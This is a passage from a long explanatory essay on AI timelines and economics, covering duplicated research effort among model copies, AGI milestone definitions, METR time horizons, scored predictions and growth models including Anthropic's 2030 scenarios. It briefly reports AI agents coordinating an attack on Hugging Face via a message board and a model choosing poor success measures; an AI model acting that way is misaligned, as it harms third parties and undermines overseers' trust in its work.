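Adding up copies makes sense if each one contributes something, as a million copies serving different customers would, just like human clerks. Research is different, as the economist Phil Trammell explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A second factory doubles the output of goods, but a second team that produces the same blueprint adds almost nothing, since everyone can already use the first team's blueprint.

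Copies of one model tend to make the same errors and are also especially likely to repeat each other's work. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Shared errors also make extra reviewers less useful. If ten reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing an error, the chance that all of them miss it is about one in ten million if they are independent, but 20% if they all miss the same errors.

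Every new copy also starts without tacit knowledge, the things experienced staff know but have never written down, such as which of two databases is out of date. A human recruit picks these up over months, but Patel found he could not get a model to do the same.

The same uniformity could make the gap easier to close. A firm has to train each recruit separately, whereas copies can start with identical parameters and instructions and share code and experiment logs. Epoch AI thought millions of deployed copies might pool what they learned on the job and acquire missing skills very quickly. This would require models to retain what they learn, and pooling everything would presumably make the copies more alike. Trammell thinks that with different training, AI teams could eventually become more varied in their thinking than human ones.

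### The duplication penalty

Economists who model growth often represent duplicated research with an exponent. If L is the number of researchers, effective research effort is L^λ, where λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, no work is duplicated, so doubling the number of researchers doubles effective effort. Multiplying the number of researchers by 1,000 multiplies effective effort by about 178 if λ = 0.75, and by about 32 if λ = 0.5.

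The penalty applies to the number of copies but not to their speed, so by this formula the 150 million tokens per second would produce more research if divided among fewer, faster copies. 1.5 million fast copies would achieve about 3.2 times as much as 15 million slow ones if λ is 0.5, and 1.8 times as much if it is 0.75. The advantage disappears when researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

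Dramatic forecasts remain possible even with a heavy penalty for parallel work. Aschenbrenner predicted that hundreds of millions of AGIs could automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. The leading AI companies had about 10,000 employees in 2025, by Epoch AI's rough count, so 100 million AI researchers would be 10,000 times as many. Research effort would increase 100-fold at λ = 0.5, and at least tenfold unless λ were below 0.25. Progress could still increase much less than effort, because new ideas get harder to find and experiments also need chips.

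Trammell's deeper objection is that the formula implies enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone likes, however small λ is. He finds this implausible because no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over. He proposes that effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" for dividing up their work, coordinating it and combining the results. The standard forecasts of explosive progress hold if this technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows. If it improves more slowly, the explosion could take longer or not happen at all.

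### Evidence from teams of agents

Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project, are an example of parallelization technology already in use. Agents can also organize themselves without such a product, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents on the message board stayed out of the attack, so common origins were enough for large-scale cooperation but not for unanimity. This single episode isn't enough to estimate λ because there was no smaller team for comparison.

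Trammell writes that researchers have barely studied how well AI research can be divided among many agents. He suggests giving groups of increasing size the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in the same fixed period. Experimenters could then see how large a group can get before extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. The period has to be the same because progress on any problem slows as the easy improvements run out, and experimenters could mistake that slowdown for duplication.

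## Milestones: how the chosen comparison sets the forecast date

The date someone forecasts for AGI depends on what they would count as its arrival, which usually depends on what they compare AI to. Someone who compares it to a student taking an exam will look at test scores, and by that standard AGI has arguably arrived in mathematics. If the comparison is a remote worker, AGI arrives when a manager can hand over a whole job. Replacing the entire workforce takes longer because it includes the occupations that are hardest to automate. Amodei's "country of geniuses" requires AI that is better than the best people in most fields and runs in millions of copies. Two forecasters can therefore expect the same events but give dates as different as 2027 and 2060.

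The forecast date also depends on the percentage of paid human tasks that machines must be able to do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of these tasks and expected 60% within ten years. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the forecast time.

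Many recent surveys describe AGI as an employee. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it around 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, was 2047.

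Definitions don't explain every disagreement. Amodei's AI must outperform Nobel Prize winners, a higher bar than a 90th-percentile professional, yet he wrote in January 2026 that it could be 1–2 years away. The institute's definition is stricter in one respect, because it covers every non-physical occupation, and Amodei was describing a possibility, while the panel gave a median. Still, a difference of more than twenty years probably means Amodei and the panel expect different rates of progress.

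### Every task or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about two similar-sounding milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a combined forecast from the 2023 survey of a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

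These answers are in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, since AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore intrinsically human aspects of jobs, such as being accepted as a jury member.

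The word "task" may bring to mind something short and well defined, like an exam question, while "occupation" brings to mind a person with colleagues and responsibilities. But the two questions also differed in other ways. Before answering about full automation, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case first could have led them to give later dates. The survey therefore shows that the description as a whole changes the forecast, but not how much the single word contributed.

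The same gap appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), where the average forecast among 352 researchers put full automation 122 years away, much later than high-level machine intelligence. The forecast date for full automation moved 48 years closer in a single year, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the next. Such a large change suggests that respondents had only a vague idea of when the last job would be automated. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 questions used neither description, so they can't show whether the gap persists.

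Wording can change probabilities even more than dates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the institute asked about the chance of human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When respondents answered as "1 in X" and were shown examples of other unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

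### What experts expect of 2030 and 2040

The same post criticizes how the institute presented its forecasts for 2030. The institute had given its panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress. The average expert expected that in 2030, 28% of the panel would choose the slow description, in which AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society, and 23% would choose the rapid one. The institute first reported these shares as probabilities. They are not probabilities, because an expert who was sure progress would be moderate could have given the same answer if they expected colleagues to disagree about how to describe it.

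For its 2040 forecast, the institute compared AI with older technologies. On the statistician Nate Silver's scale, credit cards are a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity of the century (level 8) and agriculture of the millennium (level 9), while the rise of humans is level 10. In spring 2026, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 8 and another 35% that it would reach level 9 or 10. Among experts who had also answered nine months earlier, the share who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The scale measures how much a technology matters, not how it spreads, so experts who chose level 8 don't necessarily expect AI to take as long to spread as electricity did.

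### Brains and evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast based on "biological anchors", which were estimates of how much computation it would take to train AI that could match people. One set of anchors started from the computing capacity of the human brain and varied with whether the AI had to plan seconds, weeks or years ahead. The evolution anchor was the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, because that process had produced the human brain. Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility and calculated when AI developers could afford the computation.

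Suppose the requirement is R operations, today's largest training run uses C, and effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a factor g each year. The wait in years is

T = log(R / C) / log(g)

If R is a trillion times C, the wait is about 22 years when g is 3.6 and about 12 years when g is 10.7. Cotra expected roughly the first growth rate, and the actual rate was roughly the second, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective. Her forecast centered on the 2050s. She predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she expected. A later report card used updated figures in a successor to her model, which moved the date to 2030.

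Cotra took the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a study of image recognition. Its researchers measured how much less computation was needed each year to match a 2012 program. Matching that program had become easy, and there were few improvements left to find. Cotra then assumed even slower progress for transformative AI, and wrote that this was the part of the model she had studied least. The blogger nostalgebraist warned that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two guesses like these.

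The biological comparison remains untested, because nobody knows yet how much computation AGI needs. It had less influence on the date than its critics supposed. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and using only the anchor based on a human brain that plans hours to days ahead barely changes the forecast. The evolution anchor seems more useful as an upper limit than as a best guess, since engineers, unlike natural selection, can choose what to try next.

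### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its "time horizon", the length of task that an AI can complete with a given probability. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and usually takes the average time of the successful attempts. It runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success. If t is the human time, the curve has roughly this form:

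P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. The exponent β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in the original paper, and the leading models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reported that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by March, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to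 66 hours.

In May, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. On the same day, it warned on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research depends on were advancing fast and becoming harder to measure.

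Experts had expected slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours is about 1.4 doublings, which would take five to ten months at the rates METR has observed, so the experts' 2030 date implies a sharp slowdown.

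### What the comparison with a worker hides

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it works alone. AI agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. The AI also cannot do everything a person does in two hours. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and so far it has mostly measured software tasks.

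The professionals METR compares AI with also see each task for the first time, so they resemble a new hire or a freelancer more than an employee who knows the project. The tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can usually score the results. AI does considerably worse on messier tasks, or when people judge the whole result.

A 50% success rate would be alarming in an employee, but it doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at every task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks it always completed could use it safely for those.

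The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

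This uncertainty affects the level of the time horizons more than their trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The claim that horizons double every few months is therefore better supported than the claim that AI can do a day's work.

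The time horizons implied by ordinary office work are far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style extrapolations with data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. The extrapolated 80% horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Yet OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

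Both OpenAI figures can be right if success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. A 50% horizon of two to three hours and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would give a β of roughly 0.5. AI would then complete some long tasks and still fail many short ones, perhaps because it lacked context or because the researcher had asked for something impossible. Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that long horizons describe office work, but even a small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon.

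### The predictions so far

Several well-known predictions have come due or soon will. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Prediction | Comparison | Hedge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024: powerful AI "as early as 2026" | Country of geniuses | Could take much longer | Not here, but he gave no probability |
| Amodei, January 2026: 1–2 years away | Country of geniuses | Could take considerably longer | Open until January 2028 |
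| Aschenbrenner, 2024: AGI by 2027 | Remote worker able to do AI research | "Strikingly plausible" | Open |
| AI 2027, 2025: full coding automation, then superintelligence during 2027 | Employees, then research teams | One scenario among several | Mixed, mostly behind |
| OpenAI, 2025: automated research intern by September 2026 | Intern | A goal | Reached, by OpenAI's measurements |

Amodei's first prediction can't fail as he worded it. People who repeated it as "AGI in 2026" made a stronger claim, which will almost certainly be false. Aschenbrenner's prediction has another year to come true, but Epoch AI's trial counts against it for now, since none of the models Hong tested passed. METR (2026) judged in June that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and saw it choose poor measures of success to pursue.

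The difficulty of OpenAI's goal depends heavily on the job title it uses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is a much harder test, because choosing what to work on is a large part of a researcher's job. AI is still weak at this. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

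AI 2027 is easier to score because it makes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. At 65% of the predicted pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The group expected it somewhat later because it thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. It had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, as Longterm Wiki notes in its summary of the group's January 2026 clarification.

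The scenario's forecasts for late 2026 have had mixed results. A central version of its timelines model puts the 80% coding horizon at about three working weeks by the end of the year, but even the extrapolation that Naam considers far too high gave only 26.7 hours in September. The scenario also had AI making AI software research 1.9 times as fast by then. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3) and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where "RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, called this several months ahead of AI 2027.

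Cotra has moved furthest from her 2020 forecast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that doubling the overall pace of progress requires speeding up researchers by much more, roughly tenfold she estimates, because progress also depends on computing power. She compares this speedup to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. She rejects the comparison with a team of ten because ten people get less than ten times as much done. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

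An AI could produce such a speedup and still fail the employee test. A researcher may get far more done with an agent whose work needs checking every few minutes, even though no manager could leave that agent alone with the job. Forecasters who wait for a drop-in worker could therefore miss a large acceleration in AI research. If they track only the acceleration, they could predict that companies will replace their staff earlier than they do.

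## AI as additional workers in models of economic growth

An economy that uses AI has more labor available, whether the AI replaces employees or makes them faster. Economists have a standard way to calculate how additional labor affects gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Depending on their assumptions about AI, the result can be a one-time gain in GDP or faster growth than any country has ever had.

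### More workers, then more machines

Growth models usually start from a production function, which relates output Y to capital K (machines, buildings and computers) and labor L:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

A stands for technology, and the exponents roughly match the shares of American income that go to owners of capital and to workers. If labor doubles and capital stays the same, each worker has half as much equipment, so output rises by only about 52% (a factor of 2^0.6).

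Each machine also produces 52% more because there are more workers to use it. Investment becomes more profitable, so firms build more machines until capital has doubled too. By then output has doubled and the return on capital has fallen back to its original level. If the doubling takes ten years, it adds about seven percentage points a year to growth, and then the extra growth stops.

If the new workers were people, output per person would end up unchanged. But AI workers aren't part of the population, so output per human would double, which would be an enormous but one-time gain.

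### Workers that an economy can manufacture

A country can't build more people when business is good, but it can build more chips. In ordinary growth models, investment has diminishing returns because the same people have to operate ever more machines. If AI could do every job, firms could expand the workforce along with the machines. Doubling both would double output, so the diminishing returns would disappear. The growth rate would then be

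g = s × B − δ

where s is the share of output that people invest, B is the yearly output from each dollar of capital (AI workers included), and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year.

This doesn't guarantee fast growth, because growth depends on what AI workers cost as well as on what they can do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a technical report for Anthropic, assumes that American capital is worth 3.5 years of output and that 5% of it wears out each year. At an investment rate of 25%, growth is then about 2%, no faster than today. If AI workers were cheap enough to double the output from each dollar of capital, growth would be 9%, and if they tripled it, 16%. But chips lose value faster than buildings, and at a depreciation rate of 10% the 9% would fall to 4%.

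The data centers needed to run AI workers are expensive. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. The American buildout he projects would cost about $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the railroads or electrification took.

Growth accelerates if technology also improves, because better technology raises B. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI could make growth about ten times as fast, partly for this reason. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, compares the process to earlier history, when more people produced more ideas, which in turn supported more people. That loop weakened when people stopped having more children as they got richer. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more AI systems.

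### Automated research as a second loop

Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth models describes two things AI might let capital do. Capital could "self-replicate", when AI workers help produce more AI workers, and it could "self-improve", when AI does the research that makes technology better. In the second case, a larger economy can fund more AI researchers, whose ideas make the economy larger still, so it can fund even more of them.

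The main force against this loop is that new ideas get harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes economists who calculate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, a lasting 1% increase in research input eventually raises the stock of ideas by only about 0.35%, even if researchers never duplicate one another's work.

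If research input grows by 5% a year, the stock of ideas grows by about 1.7% a year in the long run, close to what Korinek and colleagues assume for an economy without AI. If AI let research input grow by 20% a year, the stock would grow by about 7%. The feedback loop between ideas and research slows when new ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't stop as long as the economy can keep adding researchers.

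### A bottleneck with two tasks

So far AI has been able to do everything. Now suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, designing houses and building them, and AI can only design. The two substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This means that when designs become 10% cheaper relative to construction, people buy only about 5% more of them relative to construction. If y₁ is the quantity of design work and y₂ the quantity of construction, output is

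Y = 1 / (0.5/y₁ + 0.5/y₂)

| Design work | Construction | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 |

If construction stays fixed, output can at most double, no matter how many AIs design houses. In the last row, all the human designers have become builders, which doubles construction and raises the limit to four times the original output.

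Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied how the slowest-improving parts of an economy come to dominate its costs. When AI does 100 times the original amount of design work, only about 1% of spending goes to design, and doubling that work again raises output by 0.5%. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* shows that growth can therefore stay steady even when machines do nearly everything. The same can happen in research if testing AI's ideas requires slow experiments.

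However, the limit rises quickly as AI learns more tasks. If it could do nine of ten equally important tasks for free, output could rise tenfold, or a hundredfold if all the workers moved to the tenth. Even a fourfold increase over ten years would mean growth of 15% a year. A bottleneck caps the level of output, so it prevents years of double-digit growth only if the cap is low or the economy approaches it slowly.

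### The assumptions behind double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect the economy to approach double-digit growth slowly. They are "extremely bullish" about AI's abilities and agree that a textbook model can produce explosive growth. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, because five assumptions would all have to hold.

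1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy, not just in software and a few other industries.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates. This fails if their money moves to jobs too messy to automate, services they want from another person, or goods that need scarce physical inputs.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much economic value.
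5. AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively.

A list of necessary conditions makes any outcome look unlikely. Five independent conditions that each had a 70% chance would all hold only 17% of the time. These five probably aren't independent, since an AI that could run a research program could also do much of the other work in the economy. The fifth may not be necessary. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, growth passes 15% with almost no contribution from faster discovery, although the scenario assumes AI so capable that it would probably have had to improve itself.

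Moll and Imas also argue that adding AI to the economy is different from adding a million human workers. Human workers can take messy and physical jobs, so many would go wherever labor was scarce. AI can add labor only to the tasks it is able to do, which is why growth stalled in the two-task economy. Unlike human workers, AI also has no wages to spend.

A post on Imas's blog, *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes an extreme case of the spending problem. On an imaginary island, machines take over all fishing and coconut picking, and the workers earn nothing. The owners want only ten fish and ten coconuts each, 200 items in all. The machines could produce 10,000 items but make only 200 because nobody would buy the rest, so output falls.

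The result holds only if the owners have all they want. Rich people today buy things besides food and invest much of what they don't spend. The owners might pay for medical research or more datacenters, and a government could tax them and give the money to everyone else. A collapse in demand could still interrupt a boom if incomes fell before such spending grew, but the island example is weak evidence that a collapse would hold growth down for 15 years.

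### Replies from the other side

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. That is a fairly modest claim, since several obstacles could together delay the acceleration for decades even if each is surmountable.

Their best reply to the bottleneck argument is that if AI took over a large share of the world's work within a few years, output would jump even if growth later settled down. Epoch AI tested this in GATE, its model of AI and the economy. Growth passed 30% a year once AI had automated about 50–70% of tasks, and growth usually still accelerated sharply when tasks were much poorer substitutes for one another. GATE's default elasticity works out at about 0.6, close to the 0.5 in the two-task example. But Epoch AI called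 the speed of the simulated boom "far too aggressive to be plausible", so the result is better evidence that bottlenecks needn't prevent a large acceleration than that growth will reach 30%.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks. His opponent, the economist Matt Clancy, put it at 10–20%. Both estimates are conditional on that automation, so Besiroglu's 65% is compatible with doubt that it will come soon.

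The two sides also have different periods in mind. Coefficient Giving says explosive growth would require AI to replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories. It thinks such AI could plausibly arrive this century. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will be able to do these jobs, a question growth theory can't settle.

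### What the forecasts would mean after 15 years

Moll and Imas suggest first thinking about how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year. They offer 4–5% as a reasonable baseline, though not as a forecast. The economist Gad Levanon expects 3–4% through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

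The table shows how large the economy would become if each rate lasted 15 years.

| Source | Growth per year | Output after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 2% | 1.3 times today's |
| Levanon | 3–4% | 1.6–1.8 times |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 1.8–2.1 times |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 4–8 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | At least 51 times |

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both said growth *could* reach these rates, and neither said it would stay that high for 15 years. Amodei's range is also lower than his phrase "compressed 21st century" might suggest. Fitting a century of ordinary 2% growth into ten years would take growth of about 22% a year, so he apparently expects the whole economy to speed up less than biology.

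Moll and Imas also cite an Anthropic researcher, Sholto Douglas, who recommended "pricing in economic doublings" for the 2030s. They read this as growth of 100% a year. Douglas may have meant much slower growth, since two doublings in a decade would require only 15% growth a year.

An economy can improve people's lives in ways these rates don't measure. Trammell told Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity". Statisticians weight each product by what people spend on it, so a service that AI makes nearly free can become far more useful while barely affecting measured growth. Moll and Imas agree that GDP may not fully measure the benefits of AI.

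### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues calculated what American GDP would be at the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions. They call these scenarios, not predictions, and assign them no probabilities. The dollar amounts are in 2025 prices and come from Anthropic's accompanying web page, *What will our economic future look like?*

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
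|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | More than 100% |
| GDP | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The model uses the same elasticity as the two-task example, 0.5, so it includes bottlenecks. AI directly affects only cognitive work such as management, sales and office jobs. In the extreme scenario, AI does about half of that work by 2030. It does nine-tenths of its share without a human and creates no new tasks for people.

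Most of the extra $11 trillion or so in that scenario comes from investment. The capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI, while productivity, measured as output from a given amount of labor and capital, is only 13% higher. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital expand more easily than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, because investors around the world finance computing equipment and it takes only a year or two to build. Growth would be slower if financing or electricity became available more slowly.

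The research loop contributes almost nothing. By 2030 the stock of ideas is just 0.6% larger in the extreme scenario than without AI. This is partly because, in the model, new ideas make workers more productive but don't make AI better. Any gains from AI improving itself are already in the assumed productivity figures. Korinek and colleagues therefore consider their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound, and more than one of the economists who reviewed the model told Anthropic it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technology.

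The 15.4% is also the growth rate during a transition. In the model, AI adoption follows S-shaped curves that flatten as AI runs out of cognitive work to take over. Growth would probably slow after that unless robots took over physical work, a possibility the model leaves out.

The top figure has spread without most of this context. International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founder Claims AI Could Add Trillions To U.S. GDP* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, speaking at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok in October, said AI could raise American output from about $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. Even without AI, GDP reaches about $33.5 trillion in the model. Clark's number also comes from a scenario that some reviewers thought was better read as a thought experiment.

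Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how much people will use it. Putting the median answers into the model gave results close to the substantial scenario. About 10% of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

### Effects so far

AI has increased spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the datacenter boom's effect on the American economy by the third quarter of 2026. Investment in datacenters and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money went to imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output.

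The boom in AI stocks made shareholders richer, and they spent more. With this effect included, Furman's estimate rises to 0.6%, and unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower. If datacenter investment and the stock gains both disappeared, the same model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year, which is well short of a recession.

These estimates cover the cost of building an AI workforce but not what it produces. Furman left productivity out of the calculation and calls the signs of a gain "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, also find small effects so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

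Others see the same pickup in productivity growth as the start of a larger one. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported a Stanford economist's view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered a "harvest phase", in which firms benefit from the time and money they spent reorganizing around a new technology. That may be happening, but the rise began before the technology spread, so it is poor evidence for this view.

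The lack of a clear productivity gain doesn't count against rapid growth later. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects 14% of tasks and that people use it for a tenth of the work in those tasks. Labor's share of income is 60%, and the assumed log gain on each piece of work is 0.30 to 0.45. Multiplying these numbers gives a total productivity gain of only 0.25–0.4%, which would be hard to detect in national statistics even if the extreme scenario were coming true. The three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two should show how quickly AI is improving and spreading.

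### A bet on 15% growth

Moll bet money on his view in August 2026, with Andrew Ho on his side and the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen on the other. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person, in any quarter through the end of 2033, is at least 15% above its highest level from any quarter a year or more earlier. Measuring from the previous peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population.

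MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000. At those odds the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%, so Moll and Ho presumably think the chance is lower and MacAskill's side thinks it is higher. MacAskill's side may need to be more confident than that, because they would win only if everyone was getting much richer, and extra money would then matter less to them.

EconoTimes reported that by November, Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, and Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) called the disagreement genuine and sided with Moll.

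The threshold is so high that Moll could win the bet even if he is wrong about growth. If American income per person grew by 14% a year for seven years, it would reach two and a half times its starting level, and MacAskill would still lose. Anthropic's extreme scenario would only narrowly meet the threshold. An earlier bet allows more time but has a higher threshold. *Explosive Growth Bet* says that Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if, before 2043, the world's output or energy consumption in a single year exceeds the previous peak by more than 30%.

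## Immigrants, trading partners or capital: who gains from AI labor

An economy can grow quickly while most people's wages stay flat, so workers can't predict their pay from a growth forecast alone. Human workers' pay depends on what AI workers compete with, how much AI workers cost, and who receives the money they earn. People who describe AI workers as immigrants, as a trading partner or as capital make different assumptions about these three factors.

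### Immigrants who earn nothing

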